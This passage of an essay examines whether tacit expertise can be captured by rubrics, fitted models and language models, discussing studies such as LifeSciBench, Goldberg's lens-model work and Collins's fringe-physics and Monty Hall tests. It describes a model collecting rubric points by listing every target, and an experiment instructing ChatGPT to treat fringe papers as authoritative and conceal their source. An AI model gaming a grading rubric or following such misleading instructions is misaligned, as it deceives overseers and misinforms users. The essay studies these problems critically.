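In 2014 the economist David Autor applied the same idea to employment and called it Polanyi's paradox. A programmer can automate a task only if she can specify the steps, and people cannot specify the steps of many things they do easily. Computers therefore replaced workers in routine jobs such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work. They did much less to replace managers and scientists, who rely on judgement and persuasion, or cleaners and cooks, who have to see, move and adapt to messy surroundings. Because many of the routine jobs had paid middling wages, Autor could explain why employment had grown in high-paid and low-paid jobs but shrunk in between.

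Critics replied that a machine does not have to do a job the way people do it, just as an engineer could balance a bicycle with Polanyi's formula. A machine can also learn from examples instead of instructions. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Its developers had trained it on many games rather than writing down what makes a position good. Autor's paradox explains well what limited programmers who had to write out every step, but that limit does not apply to systems that learn.

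### Better interviews

Psychologists and trainers tried to get more out of the experts by asking better questions, using methods called cognitive task analysis. An interviewer takes an expert through a particular case, or has her think aloud while she works, rather than asking for her rules in general. At each decision, he asks what she noticed, what else she considered and what a beginner would have got wrong. He usually repeats this with several experts and combines the results into a list of steps, a decision tree or a set of if-then rules.

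In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues measured what surgeons at the University of Southern California leave out when they teach. They filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with surgeons. On average, the lessons left out about half of the actions and more than 70% of the decisions. In the interviews, systematic questioning raised the share of steps a surgeon described from under half to about two thirds.

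The study covered only three surgeons and one procedure, which is a small basis for a general figure. The full list also came from interviews with surgeons, so it could not include anything none of them could put into words. The study shows that good questions can recover much of what experts omit, which is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms, but it cannot show how much remains unrecovered.

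### A model that watches instead of asking

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model write guidance from records of what experts did. Researchers had long fitted statistical models to experts' past decisions, but those models produce weights and scores, and Cho and colleagues wanted advice that a beginner could read.

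Wang and colleagues collected 700 short exchanges from online mathematics lessons with children in the first five years of American primary school. Each exchange ended with a child's mistake and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one that an expert teacher wrote later. In one exchange, a child decides that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point, while the expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

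Wang and colleagues had also carried out a cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors. The analysis produced a three-step framework: work out what type of error the child made, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options, such as "careless" for the error or "provide a hint" for the strategy.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract how the expert teachers think. The guidance that they later showed to beginners had eight steps:

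1. Identify the student's mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort at the start of the reply.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Provide a corrective example.
6. Encourage the student to try again.
7. Check that the student has understood.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

They also had GPT-4o write one set of guidance without seeing any exchanges, and another based on the exchanges but limited to three steps, like the interview framework.

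In a preregistered experiment, 456 American adults who had never tutored mathematics each read one set of guidance, or none, and saw three worked examples. Each then replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| What the beginners read | How far they scored below the experts |
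|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.84 |
| Model's guidance, written without the exchanges | 0.48 |
| Model's guidance from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's guidance from the exchanges, no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The eight-step guidance cut the gap between experts and novices by 0.517 points more than the interview framework did. Novices who read the guidance scored about the same as experts, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish that they were equally good.

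Most of the improvement was in caring, where the eight steps beat the interview framework by 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies from people with the eight steps opened with something like "Good try", which is easy to do when instructed. The interview framework lists encouragement only as one of many options.

This makes it doubtful that the model had discovered anything deep about teaching. In a related experiment, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, following different guidance. General tutoring tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the guidance from the exchanges. The tips did at least as well on caring but clearly worse on usefulness, so the exchanges seem to have taught the model something specific about correcting mathematical mistakes. The researchers did not try the website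 tips on human beginners.

The scoring is a more serious problem. When eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order, but only 0.54 for usefulness alone. GPT-4o also rated the expert teachers' replies just 0.04 points above those it wrote without guidance. Either the experts were hardly better than an unaided model, or the scores missed much of their expertise. No child read any of the new replies, so nobody knows which guidance would have helped children learn.

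The comparison also put the human experts at a disadvantage, because their framework sorts replies into types, while the model's guidance tells a beginner what to do next. Four tutors trying to write a one-page guide for beginners might have done better. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, but the main results of the experiment with model-written replies also held with two newer models from Anthropic. An older, weaker model produced guidance that did worse than the interview framework. Even so, the experiment covered one short task in a subject where the expert's behaviour consists of a few written sentences. A model could not have learned to suspend a sapphire crystal this way, because a transcript would not have recorded how much grease was on the thread.

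### Rubrics

Experts can also write down how to recognise a good answer instead of how to produce one. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, and developers use rubrics to grade models on work that has no single correct answer. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes 750 biology tasks from OpenAI and the company Tacit Labs. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in industry.

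Each scientist wrote a task as she might put it to a colleague, along with a rubric averaging 25 criteria. Each criterion must concern a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader must be able to tell from the answer alone whether it is met. Other experts checked the facts and made sure the task asked for what the rubric rewarded. An automated grader checks each criterion, adds up the points earned and divides by the total available. An answer passes if it scores at least 70%.

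One task provides measurements from many small spots on a slice of cervical tumour. The model has to sort the spots into four groups, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. These therapies attack cells that carry a particular molecule, so a good target is common in the tumour and rare elsewhere. The criteria that Liu and colleagues print for this task add up to 76 points, and the full rubric has more. Suppose that one answer recommends a single therapy, aimed at the molecule NECTIN4, and that another names all five molecules on the rubric's list and recommends therapies for two of them:

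| Criteria | Points available | One therapy | Every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the groups of cells | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Names possible targets, with figures for one | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| Recommends NECTIN4 and HER3, with a drug for each | 22 | 11 | 22 |
| Warns that another type of drug may not work well | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 76 | 47 (62%) | 76 (100%) |

The first answer fails even though it did what the task asked. A model does not need to list everything to pass, since an answer that recommended both therapies and named no other targets would score 61 points. But every extra target earns three points, and none of the printed criteria deducts any. Naming F3, one of the five molecules, earns points even though, according to the same rubric, 80–90% of the spots outside the tumour carry it. A model could collect all these points by naming every molecule a specialist might mention,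 without showing that it can tell a good target from a poor one.

A doctor treating a patient mainly needs that choice. It is hard to put into a rubric because it depends on how the parts of an answer fit together, and the criteria assess each part separately. Adding up points also lets several small successes offset a mistake that would ruin the whole plan. Tasks without a verifiable answer also needed at least 90% agreement among experts, which makes the grading fairer but leaves out questions on which good specialists differ, as MYCIN's raters did over penicillin.

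On the benchmark, a model can earn many of the points for a task it rarely passes. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested, which newer models have since overtaken, passed 36.1% of the tasks. On another 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the points but passed less than a fifth of the time.

The problem gets worse if developers use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, because training then favours whatever earns points. An expert could add a penalty for recommending more than two therapies, but she would first have to realise that a model might do this. She would probably never need to write this rule down for a human colleague.

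## Learning judgement from records of past decisions

Experts who write rules or rubrics have to put part of their judgement into words. A developer can avoid this by collecting an expert's past decisions and fitting a model that predicts them. The tutoring experiment also started from experts' replies, but GPT-4o had to turn them into advice for people to read. A model that makes the judgements itself doesn't need this advice. Psychologists were building simple models of this kind by the 1960s, and they found that a model often judged slightly better than the person whose decisions it was fitted to.

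### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described people as using a lens of cues to judge what they cannot observe directly. A college admissions officer, for example, cannot observe how well an applicant will do, so she relies on test scores, school grades and a teacher's rating, which are all imperfect guides.

A researcher can describe her predictions as a weighted sum of these cues:

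prediction = b₁ × test score + b₂ × school grades + b₃ × teacher's rating + remainder

Linear regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ that bring the sum closest to her predictions. The sum without the remainder is the model of the judge. The researcher can fit another weighted sum to the grades the students later earned, which gives the best weights for predicting grades from these cues.

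The lens model equation, in the form that Tucker gave it in 1964, relates both sums to the officer's accuracy:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every symbol in it is a correlation. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes.
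- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcomes, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows them.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, or how closely the model of the judge follows her predictions.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and shows how well her weights match the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders, which are the parts of the outcomes and of her predictions that the sums miss.

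Regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the cues, so neither remainder can be correlated with either weighted sum. Her predictions can therefore agree with the outcomes only if the weighted sums agree, which gives the first term, or the remainders agree, which gives the second.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and G is 0.95, so the officer weights the cues almost perfectly but does not apply her weights in the same way every day. If C is 0, her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.53. The model of her applies the same weights every time, so its consistency is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.67. The model is more accurate than the officer using only her own policy, because fatigue and distraction don't affect it.

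Now suppose she also interviews the applicants and notices who is curious about the subject, but nobody records this. Her departures from the weighted sum then tend to be in the right direction. If C is 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.71 × 0.6, or 0.17, and her accuracy rises to 0.70. The model stays at 0.67 because it has no information about the interviews. With these numbers, she is more accurate than the model whenever C is above about 0.31.

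### Models that beat their judges

Goldberg (1970) tested this in *Man versus Model of Man*, using ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings without using these diagnoses, then checked both the ratings and the models against the diagnoses.

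The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was built from for 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%). The improvement was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. The models were still more accurate in 79% of comparisons when Goldberg built each one from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the others, so the improvement did not come from testing the models on the cases used to build them. The psychologists believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns across the scores, but C, which measures how well they used such patterns, averaged only 0.08, too little to make up for their inconsistency.

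A model that copies a judge also copies her mistakes. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so the scores contained much more information than the psychologists or their models used. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, which was better than the typical model of a single psychologist. Fitting a model to that average did not improve the result, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best individual psychologist reached 0.39, so a model of a whole profession's judgement may do better than a typical member but worse than the best one.

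Later reviews found the same advantage for models across many more tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and the models of those judges averaged 0.64. However, Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the equation and did not test the models on new cases.

They also found signs that experts know things the models don't capture. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves than when researchers gave them the values, which suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had not measured. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked at 52 tasks that resembled real decisions. The models outperformed novices by 0.12 but experts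 by only 0.03, which is too small to rule out no difference. When they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the pattern changed, and they found no clear evidence that expertise mattered.

### From weighted sums to neural networks

A neural network can imitate experts in much the same way, using far more cues and a far more flexible formula. Developers train it to predict what the expert did next, such as a move in a game, a diagnosis or the next word of a reply, so nobody has to state a rule.

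A network can also learn that one cue matters only when another is present, which a simple weighted sum misses. It can therefore learn some of what C captures in the lens model. The rest depends on information missing from the records, which a more powerful network cannot recover.

Suppose a company has 1,000 support chats that begin with a customer who cannot log in. In 700, the agent asked a question first, and in 300, the agent reset the password immediately. Training a model on these chats pushes its probability of asking a question towards 0.7, because that gives the lowest average penalty. If the developers have the model always choose the more likely action, it will ask a question every time.

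This would be an improvement if the 300 agents were just in a hurry, and the model would beat them as Goldberg's models beat the psychologists. But if those agents could see on another screen that the account was locked, always asking would discard good judgement. The transcripts look the same in both cases, so the developers cannot tell inconsistency from expertise without finding out how the chats ended or what else the agents could see.

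### What the records leave out

Nurses in neonatal intensive care could sometimes tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the nurses could not at first explain how they knew. When researchers asked them in detail about particular babies, they described a range of signs, including some that were not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. If the nurses had never recorded these signs in the babies' charts, a model trained on the charts could learn that a nurse had raised the alarm, but not which signs had led her to do so.

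Interviews turned these cues into a training programme for new nurses, so much of this knowledge was relational in Collins's terms. A developer could also add a camera or ask nurses to record more. But someone must first suspect that a cue is missing, and they may have no reason to if a model predicts most of the nurses' decisions correctly.

Records can also lack the outcomes of the options that experts turned down. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A model can still learn to imitate the loan officers, because the bank has a record of every decision. But the missing outcomes make it harder to check whether the officers were right, or to train a model that does better.

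Suppose that 1,000 applicants have identical files. An officer lends to 600 of them, and 60 default. If none of the 400 she refused would have defaulted, the default rate for the whole group is 6%. If all 400 would have, it is 46%. An analyst can get a single estimate of 10% by assuming that the refused applicants would have defaulted as often as the accepted ones. But if the officer noticed something in the interviews that was not in the files, the people she refused may have been worse risks.

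Recent statistical work still needs such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers on two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded details, those the expert accepted must not differ systematically from those the expert rejected, and every kind of case must have some chance of acceptance. When the expert may have seen more than the records contain, the paper gives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of error.

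Comparing several decision-makers can help, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods for doing so. If applicants reach loan officers more or less at random, a lenient officer's loans show what would have happened to some of the people a strict officer refused. But there are no outcomes for applicants whom every officer refuses. A model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to these cases and may get them wrong, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out.

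A developer could instead trust the experts where they consistently agree and use the outcomes elsewhere. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests such a method in simulations that resemble a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn how a case turned out only if they choose to follow up on the call. The method did best in most of the simulations, but it passes on any mistake that all the experts share.

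Experts also leave out many of their own failures. A reader or a model could not learn about the twenty failed attempts from a journal article describing only the sapphire suspension that finally worked in Glasgow.

Leaving out failures can also make a poor method look good. Suppose that laboratories try one technique 1,000 times and succeed 50 times, and try another 10 times and succeed 5 times. If they publish only the successes, a model that imitates published work will favour the common technique by ten to one, even though it works 5% of the time and the rare one works half the time. To learn the success rates, the model would need laboratory notebooks that record the failures too.

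### Suggestions for support agents

Customer support avoids several of these problems. The conversations are in text, the company keeps them all, and it usually learns within the hour whether the customer's problem was solved. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses for a large software company. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes.

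The company introduced a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Its developers had fine-tuned the model on past conversations, with labels showing whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

Agents received the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared how each agent's work changed after getting it with how the work of agents without it changed over the same months. They fitted this equation:

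yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between agents, and δₜ for anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as the tax season. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the agent had the tool and 0 otherwise, Xᵢₜ is the agent's experience in the job, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains. The aim is to estimate β, the effect of the tool.

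The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by an estimated 0.30, from an average of 1.97, or about 15%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, while customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers had chosen who got the tool first, so the agents with it might have differed from the others in ways the equation did not account for. But the company had also run a small pilot that assigned the tool at random, and the 22 agents who received it improved by similar amounts.

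| Agents | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|
| All agents | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Less skilled and less experienced | About 30% more problems solved per hour |
| Most skilled | Little change in productivity, with slightly lower quality |

New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool captured what the best agents did and passed it on to the others, which would explain why the best agents gained so little from it.

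Other evidence fits this explanation. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, and less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. When technical faults interrupted the tool, agents still worked faster than before they first had it, especially those who had followed it closely. They had apparently learned something, so the gains did not come only from less typing.

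But the agents could have learned other things that would produce the same results. The tool improved their English, and GPT-3 could write fluent English before anyone trained it on the company's chats. An agent who picked up better phrases would sound more like the top performers and keep using those phrases during an outage. The tool also found the right technical documents, so an agent might have learned the solution to a common fault from one of them. In both cases, the weakest agents would have had the most to gain.

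The researchers did not run an experiment to separate these explanations. They could have given some agents a model trained on top performers' chats and others the same model trained on average agents' chats, with the same documents available to both groups. A difference between the groups would have shown how much the best agents' practice contributed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the earlier evidence only as "consistent with" the spread of better workers' practices. It also found signs that AI can disrupt top agents' work, which could explain some of the loss of quality among top agents at the American company.

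Even if the tool did spread the best agents' habits, it may still have been possible to put those habits into words. For instance, good agents often asked more questions before deciding what was wrong, and a manager could tell a beginner to do the same. The study makes it plausible that a model can pass on unwritten practices, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can pass on practices nobody could write down.

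The tool may also reduce the supply of good examples. The top agents increasingly followed its suggestions, even though their conversations became slightly worse. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have fewer original solutions to learn from when new problems appear.

### Which experts are worth copying

A model can learn to predict an expert's decisions even if those decisions are bad. Klein had spent much of his career studying people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements often worked, while Kahneman had mostly studied how often intuitive judgements go wrong. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it.

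For an expert's judgement to be reliable, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out if he misread it. A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but few valid cues from public information, because other traders would already have acted on them. Experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. A model trained on the decisions of stock traders or political experts would inherit their confident language but could gain little from their experience.

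Kahneman and Klein also warn against treating a whole profession as skilled or unskilled. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An auditor's confidence is a poor guide to which decisions she makes well, so developers who want to copy her judgement have to check each kind of decision separately. Scientific judgement often fails the condition of quick feedback. Developers can also use a journal editor's decisions as training data, but the editor may wait years to learn whether a rejected paper was right.

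Feedback can be quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he suspected. A model trained on his predictions would have looked accurate on his ward's records, because the patients he picked did fall ill.

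## Whether a model trained on text can share a community's tacit knowledge

The support tool learned from one company's chats, labelled by how well each had gone. Developers train a general language model mostly on text without labels, including articles, textbooks and arguments on internet forums. Much of this text comes from communities with collective tacit knowledge, such as a shared sense of what is worth reading and which questions are sensible. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether a model can learn this from the members' writing.

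### Davies's three constraints

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies asked what it would take for a neural network to know a rule that nobody had programmed into it. MYCIN's rules were explicit, and anyone who understood the program could find them in it, but a network has no such list. A network conforms to a rule if it gives the answers the rule would give, but this doesn't show that it knows the rule, because the same answers can fit other rules. If a network correctly tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, its answers may fit equally well the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. W. V. Quine had raised the same difficulty about people. Many sets of grammatical rules fit what a speaker says, so if she cannot state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the rules she follows.

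Davies answered that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside the system that causes its behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three constraints using an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as "the Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" do.
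- Causal systematicity: inputs that share a pattern of meaning must reach their outputs through a common mechanism. All sentences about the Eiffel Tower would go through one mechanism, for example, and all sentences about the Brandenburg Gate through another.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong together must share a physical property that sends them to the same mechanism, such as a unit that becomes active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower. Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.

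A network that had memorised every sentence separately could give the same answers without being causally systematic. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart because altering a common mechanism changes the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while altering one memorised sentence changes only that answer. Davies can therefore reply to Quine that two systems with identical behaviour may follow different rules, and that an experiment can reveal the difference.

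Davies thought that neural networks fail the constraint of syntactic structure because they represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and this pattern changes with context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If these patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the network processes them by the same mechanism.

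### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that Davies's requirement is stricter than necessary. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings end up near each other. She proposes that nearness can replace the identical property Davies required, as long as the model processes neighbouring points in the same way.

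Her evidence that a model does this comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model:

1. They gave the model a sentence that it completed correctly, then corrupted its internal activity until it got the answer wrong.
2. They restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the right answer back. Certain layers in the middle of the network turned out to matter most.
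3. They changed the parameters in one of these layers to associate the Eiffel Tower with Rome instead of Paris.
4. They checked whether the model also gave the new answer when they worded the sentence differently, and whether it still got unrelated facts right.

The edits usually carried over to the rewordings and mostly left other facts unchanged. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had only memorised a sentence, the edit would not have had such wide effects, so Budding takes the results as preliminary evidence of a common mechanism.

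An edit that changed only the exact sentence it targeted, or that disturbed unrelated facts, would count against her. Meng and colleagues saw some of both. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found something more damaging, that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the ones that had seemed to hold the fact. A successful edit therefore does not show that the model originally used that layer to reach its answer. The edit may just add a new association strong enough to override the old one, wherever it was.

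Budding accepts that a mechanism may be spread over several layers, and that one early model is a small sample. Her argument would fail if researchers found that models use a separate mechanism to produce "Paris" for each phrasing of the question. It would also be weakened if neighbouring embeddings often led to unrelated processing, because she relies on the model processing them in similar ways.

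Even if Budding is right, a model with tacit knowledge in Davies's sense may lack what Polanyi and Collins had in mind. Davies calls knowledge tacit when an observer cannot read the rule directly from the system. Polanyi was concerned with what the knower cannot say, but a model can easily produce the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." Collins was concerned with what a group shares without having written it down, but people have written down the Eiffel Tower's location many times. Budding also sets aside whether any of this should be called knowledge. Her argument makes it plausible that training can build rule-like structures into a network without anyone stating the rules, but it doesn't show whether physicists' articles contain enough for a model to learn how physicists judge one another's work.

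### Why physicists ignored a competent-looking paper

Collins and Thorne think that they do not. They draw on a study from 2014, in which Collins sent a paper to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up. A physics professor had written it, and it attacked the standard design of detector, in which laser light travels through a vacuum. One of the physicists remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They all recognised it as fringe science anyway, and decided not to study it further. Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field into a list of eight grounds:

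1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways they could not fully describe.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article, or a similar one by the same author.
6. The author had achieved little in science.
7. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations.
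8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were out of date.

Collins supplied the first ground, and the physicists supplied the others. Collins and Thorne argue that almost all of these grounds are tacit, and that physicists learn to apply them mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. For example, a program could count how often a journal's authors cite each other, but somebody would have to decide how many citations are too many. Collins and Thorne wonder whether their own paper would fail such a test, since it cites Collins so often.

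They also point out that a model could not just dismiss whatever is rare in the literature, because every new idea is rare at first. The physicists knew this, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. When Weber claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, the physicists listened to him because he had earned their respect.

The list does not show that a model would judge the paper badly. An author's publications, a journal's citations and the long history of failed attacks on relativity are already on record. A physicist who has never heard of the author is using her memory as a quick substitute for looking him up, and a model with access to a literature database could look him up. Style is harder to look up, but a model trained on both mainstream and fringe physics might learn to recognise it.

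Collins and Thorne allow that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but they reply that physicists would not be comfortable replacing their own judgement with statistics. That may be true, but a model could make the same choices as physicists even if they didn't trust it. Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to a model and compare its verdict with theirs.

### Telling a model to trust fringe papers

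In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave fringe papers to a model to show how easily somebody could make it mislead the public. Two physicists chose the papers from viXra, an online archive for unorthodox work. Ten were on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force.

The researchers uploaded each set of papers to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Choosing the papers took only about ten hours for each field.

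The team then put eleven basic questions to the customised models and to ordinary ChatGPT, and two experts marked the answers out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the customised model 1.4. According to the customised model's answers, LIGO, the American observatory that first detected the waves, had recorded real signals, but these were not ripples in spacetime. The answers were fluent, and the team members who were not physicists could not have spotted the errors without help.

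This is a real danger for anyone who uses such a model without knowing about the instructions. But a physicist could write similar answers if told to assume that the ten papers were right, so the experiment does not show that the model could not recognise fringe science. Ordinary ChatGPT agreed with the experts, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise fringe science, because the questions concerned settled physics, where there is far more mainstream writing than any other kind. It would be more revealing to give a model new mainstream and fringe papers, with no instructions about which to believe, and compare its choice of what to read with that of physicists in the field.

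Collins and colleagues also report that models handled some harder questions badly. One prompt asked for a journal article about a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO's search to identify it. When the researchers asked about detecting an unusual kind of wave, some models gave bizarre answers that apparently overlooked facts any insider takes for granted, such as that nobody can turn a large detector to face another way.

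### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested models on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show has a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the other two. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because the chance that the car is in box A is still 1/3, so the chance that it is in box B is now 2/3.

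In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still advised switching on grounds of probability, although the contestant could see what was behind each door. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed the glass doors online in the meantime, and that developers had either trained newer models on these discussions or corrected the answer by hand.

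In late April 2025 they tried a version they thought nobody had discussed. The few survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game. A contestant chooses box A, and the host opens box C and shows a goat. Should the contestant switch to box B? All 20 models recommended switching. Several answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only to state that the mathematics was the same. No answer mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

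Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle to a group of people and then asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and left out four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they argued about the original solution. All ten remaining replies mentioned that the goat might now be worth more.

Counting only those ten replies exaggerates how well people did, because someone who answered "yes" without explaining may never have thought about the goat's value. But even ten out of 14 is very different from none out of 20. Another weakness is that the question does not state which prize the contestant wants, so switching is correct for anyone who still wants the car. People who hear the apocalypse version right after the ordinary puzzle may also guess that the researcher added the apocalypse for a reason. Noticing this takes social understanding, which Collins and Thorne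 say models lack, but it is a different ability from knowing what survivors need.

Novels and survival guides cover food and fuel after a disaster at length. The models had probably trained on all the information they needed to conclude that a goat might be more useful, but they did not use it. Collins and Thorne have another explanation for such mistakes, which they call overshadowing. An answer that people have written many times for one problem can displace the right answer to a slightly different one.

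They take two examples from Nikhil Anand, who gave altered puzzles to GPT-4o. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that may cause its death. Anand told the model that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%. He also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that could carry the farmer and one animal. One crossing would have been enough, but the model described several, as the well-known puzzle with a wolf and a cabbage requires.

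Training on prediction can produce this kind of mistake because the wording of a famous puzzle strongly predicts the text that follows. A single changed word has to outweigh thousands of examples in which the usual answer followed. Collins and Thorne accept that overshadowing might also explain the answers to their apocalypse question. If it does, the test shows that models had trouble using what people had written, and gives little support to the claim that models needed to hear people talk.

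Developers have since replaced most of the models in the test, and Collins and Thorne give no results for later ones. They predicted that models would answer differently within a year or two, once people had written about the new puzzle. If a current model mentions the goat, it may reason better, or its training text may have included a discussion of the answer. We would learn more from repeated failures, since they would count against both the prediction and the models. The fairest test would use new, unpublished puzzles.

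Collins had already tried a similar puzzle, in which the doors stayed opaque but the goats defecated on the way into their boxes, which would give away where they were. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they do not know how. The result is a problem for their view that models get better at such puzzles because people write down the answers, since it is hard to believe that people had already discussed this version online.

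### Missing from the text, or recoverable from it

Readers can sometimes infer knowledge that no document states. Physics articles may seldom mention that LIGO cannot be turned to face another way, but a reader can work this out from a description of a detector with two tunnels four kilometres long. Similarly, a reader who knew enough about fast electrical pulses might have realised that the TEA laser needed a short lead. However, the Glasgow group could not have inferred from published articles that its particular piece of sapphire was poor.

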